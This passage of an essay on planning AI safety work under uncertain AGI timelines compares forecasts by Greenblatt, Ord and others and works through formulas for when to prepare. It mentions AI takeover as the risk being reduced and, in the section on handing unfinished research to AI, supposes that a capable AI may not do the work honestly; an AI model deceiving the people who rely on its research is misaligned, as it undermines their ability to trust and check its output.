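A project manager and a safety planner both guard against the worse error. The manager loses money if their own project finishes late, so they want a date that it will very probably meet. The safety planner is forecasting someone else's project and suffers if it finishes early. In the running example, the correction moves the 80th percentile from 7.8 years to 14.7 but the 20th only from 2.0 to 2.5. Someone used to looking at late percentiles would consider this a drastic change, but for a planner who looks at the 20th percentile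 it is a delay of five months.

The safety planner also needs a late percentile for when the safeguard will be finished, because building it is a project that can overrun. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the safeguard should be ready in 1.54 years under the corrected forecast. A safeguard scheduled to take 1.54 years will probably miss that date if safeguards overrun as much as nuclear projects. If the overruns follow a lognormal distribution matching the study's 50% and 80% figures and are independent of when AGI arrives, the best plan is one scheduled to take about 0.8 years.

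Allowing for delays to the safeguard shortens the plan by almost nine months, while correcting the AGI forecast lengthens it by only about one month. Although nuclear projects may be a poor comparison for a particular safeguard, a planner who corrects the AGI forecast for the planning fallacy but not the safeguard's schedule underestimates how urgent the work is.

### When the planner can change the plan

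The readiness-date formula assumes that the planner makes one choice and sticks to it. Most planners can reconsider, and they will know more later, even if all they learn is that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

Suppose two years pass without AGI and with no other news. The median in the corrected forecast would then be 5.3 years away, or 7.3 years from today. The median date would have moved later, but the chance of arrival within the next two years would have risen from 15% to 24%. A precaution costing 20% of the loss it averts isn't worth taking today but would be then. A planner who rejects a precaution should therefore set a date to reconsider it, even if the median keeps moving later.

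A planner may also be able to wait for a warning. Let q be the chance that a clear warning comes early enough to put the safeguard in place before AGI arrives. In those cases, having the safeguard ready in advance prevents nothing that the warning wouldn't have prevented anyway. Ignoring the upkeep after a warning, the planner should be ready in advance when the hazard rate reaches

a / ((1 − q) × L)

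If the loss equals twenty years of upkeep, an even chance of a timely warning doubles the threshold from 5% to 10%. Under the corrected forecast, this moves the readiness date from about six months away to about thirteen months away. Lengthening the median moves it by only one month, so in this example the planner would learn more from finding out how reliable the warnings are than from refining the median.

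Construction estimates become more certain as a project advances. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives the extra time needed for 80% confidence as 75%, 53% and 26% at three successive stages of approval. Someone who can postpone a commitment until the later stages needs a much smaller margin.

Ord doubts that AGI forecasts will improve in the same way, and thinks the uncertainty probably won't resolve until the events are already happening, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. If Ord is right, q is low for any safeguard that takes long to build, and waiting for evidence has little value. Waiting could still have value for measures a government or company can take in a few days.

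Planners can also act on a trigger instead of a date. *When to Bite the Bullet?* (2013) models climate policy this way, with society acting once the yearly damage from warming reaches a critical level. In the base case, that level is $10.19 billion a year, which society would expect to reach after 122 years, though the paper calls its assumption about the cost of acting somewhat unrealistic. Acting much earlier increased total damage in the model because the reduction in harm didn't justify the cost. Triggers suit climate damage because people can watch it increase. For AGI, a trigger would have to be something observable that happens early enough before the catastrophe to leave time to put the safeguard in place.

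### Unknown costs and partial safeguards

All these formulas need the costs of being early and late, which nobody knows well for AGI. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) describes the same difficulty in ordinary policymaking, where costs can be political, social and psychological as well as financial, and can differ between policymakers and the public. It recommends repeating the calculation over a range of cost ratios and reporting where the answer changes. For example, the calculation might show that a policy is worth adopting if it costs no more than 43% of the harm it is meant to prevent. People who disagree about the costs can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

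The volcano thresholds range from 0.275%, for a one-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, to 2.046%, for a three-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$1.8 million. These two assumptions about cost change the threshold by a factor of more than seven, while the correction in the running example changes the two-year chance of AGI by a factor of less than 1.3. When costs are this uncertain, arguing about the correction is unlikely to settle whether a precaution is worthwhile.

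The probabilities may be wrong as well. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note that comparing a forecast directly with the ratio of cost to loss works only if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Weather forecasters can check this against past forecasts and adjust the threshold for acting. AGI forecasts have no such record, so a decision that would change if the probability were 19% instead of 15% requires more precision than the forecast has.

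The formulas also assume that a safeguard prevents the whole loss. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold for a precaution that only reduces it. If the precaution costs C, and M is the total loss (including C) when the event happens in spite of the precaution, it is worth taking when the probability exceeds

C / (L + C − M)

Suppose a precaution costs 8.5 and the possible loss is 100. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, M is 8.5 and the threshold is 8.5%, so it is worth taking whether the chance of AGI within two years is 19% or 15%. If it prevents only half the loss, M is 58.5 and the threshold is 17%, so it is worth taking under the original forecast of 19% but not under the corrected forecast of 15%.

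A safeguard against a single catastrophe also needs a higher hazard rate to be worth having if it prevents only part of the loss. Suppose a year of upkeep costs 7% of the loss. Under the corrected forecast, a safeguard that prevents the whole loss should be in place within about eight months. If it prevents only half, it isn't worth having until the hazard rate reaches 14%, which never quite happens in that forecast.

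## The case for planning mainly around early arrival

The calculations for long projects assumed that a finished project does the same good whenever AGI arrives. Many people in AI safety think it does more good if AGI arrives soon, and that early dates therefore deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends planning across the whole range of possible AGI arrival dates. In the leading reply, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that the range is wide but thinks most people, or at least most of the best people, should still focus on short timelines.

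Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do all of AI research and development within 2.5 years, and a 50% chance within five. This milestone is narrower than AGI, since AI could take over AI research while people were still better at other work. He thinks there are good arguments for these numbers, but admits that the arguments aren't clear-cut and that experts disagree.

This argument doesn't require early arrival to be likely. Someone with a median timeline of fifteen years could accept it if they thought that early arrival had a reasonable chance and that work aimed at it did much more good than work aimed at later arrival.

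### Why effort might do more good if AGI comes early

One reason to plan mainly around early arrival is that fewer people will have worked on AI safety by then. If AI research is fully automated by 2028, most of the people who help make that go well will be those already working on it, and each will have a large share of the influence. If it takes another ten years, governments and philanthropists will probably join in, and one more researcher will matter less.

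Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. A researcher preparing for 2028 can assume that the systems will resemble today's and that roughly the same companies will be building them. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that if AGI comes from a different technology after a long slump, it is much less clear what anyone should do now.

Greenblatt also expects a psychological benefit, because people think more practically about things that are close. This is his weakest reason, since thinking concretely about a near deadline can also cause errors, as it did for the thesis students.

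In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he rejected the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

Greenblatt's other reason is that early arrival is more dangerous, and most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. He adds that this depends on how large one thinks the risk is, and Delaney explains why. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will probably think most of the remaining risk comes from unusually early arrival, and so should work on that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may decide that humanity survives only if it gets more time, and so should prepare for later arrival.

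Both conclusions follow from an S-shaped curve relating effort to the chance of success. In the standard version, the logistic curve, a small extra effort raises the chance of success in proportion to

s × (1 − s)

where s is the chance of success without it. This is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60% if AGI comes early and 95% if it comes late. The same effort then does about five times as much good in the early case. If the chances are 5% and 50% instead, it does about five times as much good in the late case. Early arrival is more dangerous in both examples, so two people can agree about that and still disagree about where to work.

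Delaney gives two other reasons to prepare for later dates. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years, and some work, such as certain international agreements, may need many steps in sequence. But Delaney finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines slightly stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile. The readiness-date formula gives that percentile when being a year late is about 2.3 times as bad as being a year early. In the running example, the uncertain overrun ratio moves the 30th percentile from 2.6 years to 3.4, while the median moves by two years.

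### When a longer median changes the priority

Suppose a researcher who shares Greenblatt's forecast has to choose between two projects. One helps only if the automation of AI research comes within 2.5 years, and the other helps only if it takes longer. Let p be the chance that it comes within 2.5 years, E the leverage of the early project (how much good it does if automation does come that soon) and L the leverage of the late project. The early project is the better choice if

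p × E > (1 − p) × L

which means that E/L has to be larger than (1 − p)/p. With p at 25%, the early project needs three times the leverage of the late one.

The researcher then decides the forecast is too optimistic and moves the median from five years to seven and a half. A lognormal distribution that matches Greenblatt's two numbers has a log-spread of about 1.03, which is enough to calculate the effects of different corrections.

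| Correction | Chance within 2.5 years | Leverage the early project needs, relative to the late one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 3.0 times |
| Delay only arrivals more than 2.5 years away | 25% | 3.0 times |
| Multiply by an uncertain overrun ratio (median 1.5, log-spread 0.7) | 19% | 4.3 times |
| Multiply every duration by 1.5 | 14% | 6.0 times |

The early project remains the better choice under every correction if it has ten times the leverage of the late one, but if it has only twice the leverage, the late project was better from the start. The longer median can change the decision only if the early project has between three and six times the leverage, and even then, whether it does depends on why the median moved. To answer Greenblatt, a critic has to show both that early arrival has become less likely and that the extra leverage doesn't make up for it.

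Greenblatt's own forecasts show that the probability of early arrival can also fall substantially while the probability of arrival by a later date hardly changes. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. Later that year, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered these to 15% and 45%, relative drops of 40% and 10%.

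The early years lost the most probability because the new evidence was about them. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a sudden jump in 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. He also expected the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, to double about every 170 days. It would have to double every 96 days for AI to be reliable at month-long tasks by the start of 2028. For the researcher in the example, a fall in the chance of early arrival from 25% to 15% would raise the required leverage from 3 times to 5.7 times.

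In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, while warning that his guesses were unstable. New models had done better than he expected, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. At that probability, the early project needs only about 2.5 times the leverage of the late one. A researcher who put the ratio at four would have switched from the early project to the late one and back in little more than a year.

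### Which work carries over

Most projects have some use outside the scenario they were designed for. Greenblatt expects work designed for short timelines to remain useful, and generally to do little harm, if AGI takes longer. In his experience, work designed for long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early.

Adding this to the example makes a large difference. Suppose the early project would still do 60% as much good as the late one if automation took longer than 2.5 years, and the late project would do 20% as much good as the early one if it didn't. The early project is now the better choice if

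p × E + 0.6 × (1 − p) × L > (1 − p) × L + 0.2 × p × E

which simplifies to E/L > 0.5 × (1 − p)/p. All the required ratios in the table are halved. Under the harshest correction the early project needs three times the leverage, exactly what it needed before the correction when nothing carried over. However, the required ratios fall only because the early project carries over better than the late one. If both carried over equally well, the ratios would be the same as in the table.

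The main argument for planning mainly around early arrival, as Delaney points out, is that people who prepare for early arrival have time to change their plans if they are wrong, while people who prepare for late arrival don't. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives the example of research aimed at short timelines, which builds a community of researchers who can later move to other problems.

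Results from the same project can stay useful for different lengths of time. Greenblatt has recently been trying to get AI to carry out safety research by itself. The model he used early on often skipped large parts of a task, and he worked around this with better instructions and supporting software. Those fixes may be useless for later models. He also found that the biggest remaining obstacle was the AI's poor judgement about what was worth doing, and that finding could stay useful for much longer.

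Changing plans later has drawbacks, though. MacAskill and Taylor warn that some work for long timelines has to start now, and Delaney gives the example of building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. In the running example, under the forecast corrected with the uncertain overrun ratio, a five-year programme has a 57% chance of finishing before AGI if it starts today and a 44% chance if it starts in two years, so the delay reduces its expected value by nearly a quarter. The case for doing the early project first is stronger when it displaces a series of short studies than when it displaces a single long programme. Greenblatt's reply gives no cases showing which situation is more common.

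### What a rescued future is worth at different dates

Arguments about leverage usually concern how much someone can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. MacAskill and Taylor argue that the value of preventing a takeover also matters, and that it is greater if the future that follows is good. How good that future is may depend on when AI research becomes fully automated.

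Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids one, so the expected value is P × K. Work that reduces the risk of takeover raises P. Work that improves a future without takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, raises K. Each percentage point gained in one is worth more when the other is high.

Forethought compares three scenarios, in which full automation arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies achieves it first, progress then speeds up sharply, and the world is much as it is now, with no binding international agreements on advanced AI. By 2035, society has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and China may be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are equally likely to lead, and people working on AI safety have had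 nearly twenty more years to learn and build up resources. Forethought expects progress after automation to be slower in the later scenarios, which would give institutions more time to respond.

To estimate K, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. They each guessed the chance of meeting four conditions along the way, assuming that humanity avoids a takeover and meets the conditions higher in the table. The product of the four is K. (They left out a fifth factor because they had no strong view about how it varied between dates.)

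| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Those people don't go wrong in working out or agreeing what to do | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
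| Value of the future (K) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Two dangers that move in opposite directions explain the first row. Taylor thinks the United States is more likely to be the country that gains a decisive advantage if automation comes early. In the 2027 scenario, he gives a 22% chance that a small group would then seize power there. That chance falls to 7% by 2045, because slower progress and better preparation make a coup harder. Over the same period, the chance that China gains the decisive advantage rises from 10% to 50%, and Taylor gives about even odds that power would then be extremely concentrated. The middle date does best because the danger of a US coup has fallen a long way, while the danger from a Chinese lead hasn't yet risen as far.

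The catastrophes in the second row are mainly wars and biological weapons. They become slightly more likely at later dates because humanity is exposed to them for more years, but they hardly affect the result.

MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's mainly because of the third row. There, MacAskill gives some weight to the possibility that only a narrow set of values is good enough, roughly those of people sympathetic to utilitarianism. He thinks such people are most likely to have power in the 2035 scenario, which is also why his estimates rate 2035 about 22% better than 2027, compared with 14% in Taylor's.

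The fourth row covers people committing too early to values they would have rejected on reflection, AI-driven persuasion that corrupts their values, and groups with different values failing to reach a good compromise. Taylor's printed numbers for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14. Using 0.16 would make 2035 about 1.75 times as valuable as 2045 instead of 1.93 times, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

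By Taylor's numbers, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one (0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29). By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce the risk by 1.29 to 1.54 percentage points to have the same leverage as work that reduces it by one point in 2035.

These thresholds depend mostly on the third and fourth rows, which are the hardest to estimate. Together, those rows make the 2035 future 25% better than the 2027 one in Taylor's estimates and 47% better in MacAskill's. The first row makes it only 5% and 8% better, even though the authors say extreme concentration of power is the main thing lowering the value of the 2027 future. Some of the effect of the third and fourth rows is also about power, since the authors worry about it ending up with a group of, say, a hundred people. Taylor describes the numbers in both rows as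 "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the fourth. If both rows were the same in 2027 and 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill.

MacAskill and Taylor don't trust the numbers much either. They had expected later dates to be the most valuable, until they considered how much more influence China might have. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable date. Work aimed at 2027 could then have higher leverage even if it reduced the risk by slightly less. They consider their estimates less important than the general point that the calculation has to include the value of the future.

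### Different advice for different people

Whether someone can reduce the risk by 29% to 54% more in the 2027 scenario depends on what they can contribute. MacAskill and Taylor think it is plausible that researchers and policymakers can do so if they already know the field well and can start immediately. If AGI comes early, there is probably more risk left to reduce, and fewer other people will be reducing it. MacAskill and Taylor advise these researchers and policymakers to focus on short timelines, as Greenblatt does.

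They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, because it takes time to grow new projects and train new researchers. The effective altruism movement, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At that rate, the movement would be two to six times its present size in eight years. Slower progress after automation would also give funders more time to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research, which they could expand far more quickly than a human workforce.

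People who want to improve a future without takeover should tentatively focus on even later dates, such as 2045. The authors aren't sure whether they could achieve more by then. They would know more and have more resources, but they might have less influence over AI projects, particularly if governments or Chinese companies ran them. The advice is based on the higher chance of avoiding a takeover if arrival is late. If that chance were 60% for early arrival and 95% for late arrival, as in the earlier example, the same improvement would be worth about 1.6 times as much with late arrival.

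Greenblatt calls this the counterargument he has most sympathy for. He doubts that a large share of all work should go towards improving the future in this way, or that such work has more leverage on long timelines, but he is very uncertain about both. He and Forethought differ most clearly on money. His advice is for most people, while MacAskill and Taylor think that a grantmaker and a researcher with the same forecast should often plan around different arrival dates.

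The thresholds of 29% and 54% also assume that the scenarios are equally likely, since probability was deliberately left out of the analysis. Suppose automation within 2.5 years resembles the 2027 scenario, and anything later resembles the 2035 one. If early automation has Greenblatt's 25% probability and no work carries over between scenarios, work on early arrival has to reduce risk about 3.9 to 4.6 times as much as work on later arrival. Multiplying every duration by 1.5 raises this to about eight or nine times. Carry-over of 60% one way and 20% the other would halve both figures. In this example, the value of the future matters less than the probability of early arrival or the amount of work that carries over.

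### Whether short timelines justify racing

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one reader disputed Greenblatt's claim that focusing on short timelines generally does little harm. The reader argued that Anthropic and other AI companies push AI forward because they think AGI could come soon and that they should be at the forefront to try to make it safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* does say that AI could begin to have an enormous impact within a decade, and gives this as a reason to prepare seriously.

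Another reader replied that the advice wasn't meant for employees of these companies, because they have no power to make AI go well. On this view, the companies exist to build AGI and can't choose to build it more slowly, so it makes no difference whether they have a good justification. Someone objected in a third comment that employees may see their position differently and that they choose to work there. The same applies to people who fund the companies in the hope of reducing risk.

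AI companies now seem to have some freedom to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so competition still limits how long a company is willing to wait.

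The belief that AGI may come soon justifies a company in joining the race only if it also believes that its safety work will reduce the risk by more than its participation increases it. The comparison of projects earlier in this section treated the arrival date as fixed, so it doesn't apply to a company whose own research could bring that date forward.

If early arrival is more dangerous, as Greenblatt believes, that is a reason not to speed up AGI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AGI comes early and 5% if it comes late, and the chance of early arrival is 25%. The total risk is then about 14%. A company that raised the chance of early arrival to 30% by joining the race would have to reduce the early risk from 40% to about 34% to keep the total risk the same.

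## The case for planning across the whole range of dates

Ord agrees that people should prepare for early arrival, but he objects to making it the only plan. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that we are unlikely to find out in time. Some people should therefore be working on projects that take ten years.

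### Why Ord's forecast is so wide

Ord forecasts when AI could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because most plans need to have worked by then. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. In July he gave the same numbers to Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, adding that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

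Ord's median is about twelve years away, three times as far as Kokotajlo's was in early 2026. Ord gives about a 10% chance of arrival within three years, roughly a third of the 27% Kokotajlo gave to arrival by the end of 2028 (for a slightly different milestone).

Ord's case for such a wide forecast starts with the disagreement among experts. In February 2025, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord argues that anyone with a narrow forecast has to be nearly sure that equally well-informed people are wrong, even though the other side is right about half the time in a disagreement between equals. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

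Most of these experts are unsure themselves. Epoch collected the leading estimates in 2023. In every one, the date by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving was at least fifty years before the date by which it had a 90% chance.

Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the three forecasts from the 2023 dialogue, which had medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. Suppose, for simplicity, that each has a log-spread of 1. If someone who started with the middle forecast gives all three equal weight, their median stays at about 13 years, but the chance they assign to AGI arriving within two years rises from 3% to 9%. For someone who started with the shortest forecast, the median rises from 4 years to about 13, and the two-year chance falls from 24% to 9%. Giving weight to other experts therefore lowers the estimated chance of early arrival for people who began with short timelines and raises it for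 everyone else.

Several readers of the Forethought essay objected to its milestone of a transformed world. Ord gives three examples of such a world: AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader thought these could arrive years apart and would need separate forecasts. Another replied that AI able to do the second and third would speed up AI research so much that the first would soon follow. Ord conceded that the examples are vague and might not happen together, but he knew of no precise definition that would work as well. For instance, a forecast for the automation of 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last 1%, which might survive for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the deadline for making AI safe.

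### Two mistakes a government could make

When an honest expert tells a minister "we don't know", the minister may take it as permission to assume any date the experts find credible. Ord compares this to the mayor who ignores the volcano. In the interview he extended the example to a town where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

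This town should keep each defence even if the median lengthens from four years to six, because both the early and the late date remain credible. The correction could change how much the town spends on each defence, but only a far larger one could justify dropping any of them.

The other mistake is to wait for the experts to agree, which Ord doubts they will do in time. Recent history partly supports him. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year period. Forecasters therefore learned a great deal by waiting, but they still disagree by decades.

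Ord thinks most governments give too little weight to early arrival. Wiblin added that some officials expect it, or at least accept that it could happen, but that this has almost no effect on what their governments do. Institutions resist sudden changes of direction, usually for good reason.

### Hedging and betting

Ord uses "hedging" to mean that a community puts somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would warrant. He recommends hedging to governments, academics and civil society. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge heavily, and may have gone further and bet on early arrival, neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce benefits.

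He isn't sure about this, because nobody has a full list of what the field is working on. His evidence is that he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each range of dates, which would help settle the question.

In a comment on the essay, Michael Dickens denied that the field hedges well. He thinks too many people are trying to make AI safe and too few are trying to delay it, although the sooner AGI comes, the less likely the safety work is to finish in time. His *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) discusses problems that would remain even if AI did what its developers intended, such as mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. People usually respond by starting research programmes. In his comment, Dickens said he had seen almost no research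 reports on these problems that addressed how to solve them if AGI came soon. His best answer for that case is to pause AI development.

Ord and Dickens could both be right, because Ord is talking about the date people have in mind and Dickens about whether their work could succeed by that date. A field could aim most of its work at early arrival and still be badly hedged if much of that work would take too long to succeed.

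Betting on early arrival also leaves people unprepared for how different the world could be later. Ord suggests that by 2035 the leading AI companies could be gone because an investment bubble burst. China might have a strong chip industry, partly because American export controls gave it thirteen years of incentive to build one. Unemployment might be above 10%, and voters might support rules that no politician would propose today.

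For this reason Ord advises people to spend less time on daily AI news and to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. He also advises against statements that would discredit the field if AGI came late. In the interview he said that building a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if AGI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

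### What a five-year project is worth

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he believed there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. That includes time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, plus another year or more for it to influence anyone. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if AI were no concern.

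Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If full automation is the deadline, the same book keeps only half its value. The table extends the calculation to a project that takes ten years, using lognormal curves fitted to each person's stated numbers. The middle row multiplies every duration in Greenblatt's forecast by 1.5.

| Forecast | Value kept by a five-year project | Value kept by a ten-year project |
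|---|---|---|
| Ord | 80% | 57% |
| Greenblatt, median moved from 5 years to 7.5 | 65% | 39% |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 25% |

On Ord's forecast, a book has to be worth 1.25 times as much as a project that pays off immediately. On Greenblatt's, it has to be worth twice as much, or about one and a half times as much after the correction. The correction raises the value of the ten-year project by more than half and that of the five-year project by 30%. Greenblatt's rows probably understate the value kept, because his milestone is likely to come before Ord's and a book could still influence people between the two.

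Ord accepted in the interview that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but he thinks a project with ten or a hundred times the impact of the alternatives easily makes up for that. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that the organization has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. AI governance was also new to him when the field's founder, Allan Dafoe, described it to him ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

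These examples show that a slow project can have an enormous effect, but they are poor evidence of how often slow projects do. Ord chose them because they succeeded, and most new organisations and books have far less influence. His more cautious general guess is that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

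He also concedes that the present neglect of safety work can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglect gives work done now three times the leverage, a five-year project has to be worth 3.75 times as much as an immediate one on Ord's forecast, and six times as much on Greenblatt's.

Ord suspects that some people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete, and they treat that feeling as evidence against the project. But starting a project with a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late can be the right decision, even if the project does come too late.

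### Handing unfinished work to AI

The book calculation assumes that AI makes an unfinished project worthless. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could instead give unfinished safety research to a capable AI and ask it to continue. The better they already understand a line of research, the better they can direct the AI and the less they have to rely on its own judgement about what to study.

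Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions, which might take people decades to make practical. It matters less for work that could be useful soon, such as studying what happens inside current models.

If h is the share of a project's value that survives being handed over, the expected value of a project with lead time ℓ becomes

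V × (1 − F(ℓ) + h × F(ℓ))

With h at 50%, a five-year project keeps 90% of its value on Ord's forecast and 75% on Greenblatt's. Nesov's argument therefore narrows the gap between the two forecasts from 30 percentage points to 15. h matters less when the median is longer, because fewer projects need handing over.

One critic in the comments thought that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. That corresponds to an h of 10%, at which the project keeps 82% of its value on Ord's forecast and 55% on Greenblatt's, only slightly more than with no handover. The critic also warned that giving an AI a flawed theory could entrench the theory's mistakes, and that researchers who have spent years on theory have an obvious motive to believe it will stay relevant.

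Someone also has to choose to use AI for the work. One commenter thought the leaders of AI companies would make this choice, so theorists should concentrate on making their research credible to them. Another replied that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outside researchers will be able to use models nearly as good as the best. A third doubted that outsiders would have this access, because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI can do it, and might stop selling models that are too useful for cyberattacks.

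An AI powerful enough to finish the research may not do it honestly. A theorist who takes Nesov's argument seriously should therefore start with ways of checking results, since without them nobody could safely use the AI's work. Even if h were 100%, the argument would only remove the penalty for finishing late, and wouldn't show that long-term research does more good than urgent work on existing systems.

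### Dividing the dates between people

Ord wants the community to make sure that somebody is working on each plausible range of dates, while individuals specialise. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution or reach a senior government post over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

Delaney also recommends that people specialise in different dates, even if they share the same forecast. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and secondary-school pupils on later ones. The choice also depends on the type of work. Changing an AI company's internal policies can help even if AGI comes very soon, and American government policy matters at almost any date. Policy in China or in middle-sized powers matters more if AGI takes longer. Delaney adds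 that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates has a reason to focus on later dates.

Trevor Levin puts numbers on this kind of choice in *Timelines to what?*, an article in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He argues that planners should forecast when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others after AGI arrives if humanity survives it.

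A forecast of when AI research will be fully automated can differ a great deal from a forecast of when the important decisions will be made. Greenblatt's numbers imply a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028, but he puts only 15% of the important decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036. Levin then multiplies each period's share by its leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting by leverage |
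|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies this to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy during 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they treat a median of late 2033 as a deadline, the two options are equal, because they can work for seven years without the degree or for five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

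If we use the shares of important decisions instead, the person can influence 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points without the degree. With it, they miss the first 15 but get 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. Weighting by leverage changes the totals to 90 without the degree and 63 with it, which makes the degree clearly worse. Multiplier's leverage figures are rough, since Levin adapted them from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says they may be totally wrong. But skipping the degree is the better choice even if leverage in the early years is only a little more than 1.2 times that of the next eight.

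Suppose a schedule correction halved the share of decisions before 2029 to 7.5% and moved the other half into 2029–2036. The totals would then be 75 without the degree and 73.5 with it, again nearly a tie. After weighting by leverage, the years before 2029 would account for about 25% of the total instead of 44%.

Whether a community should hedge across periods or bet on one depends on whether extra effort has diminishing returns. If returns diminish logarithmically in each period, the community does best by dividing its effort in proportion to these weights. It would put 44% into the years before 2029, nearly three times their unweighted share, and the other 56% into later years. If returns never diminished, it would do best to put everything into the period with the highest weight. One person's work hardly changes the returns for everyone else, so individuals can specialise even when the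 community should spread its effort.

Levin isn't sure that the field's actual division of effort is far from these weights. He also points out that a degree is a fairly flexible investment because it is useful in many situations. Research designed for a later world is riskier, since it depends on guesses about that world.

### What AI safety leaders expect and want to fund

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees when they expected AGI and where the field should put more effort. They published the answers of the 59 leaders and researchers who agreed to share them. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said this made their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

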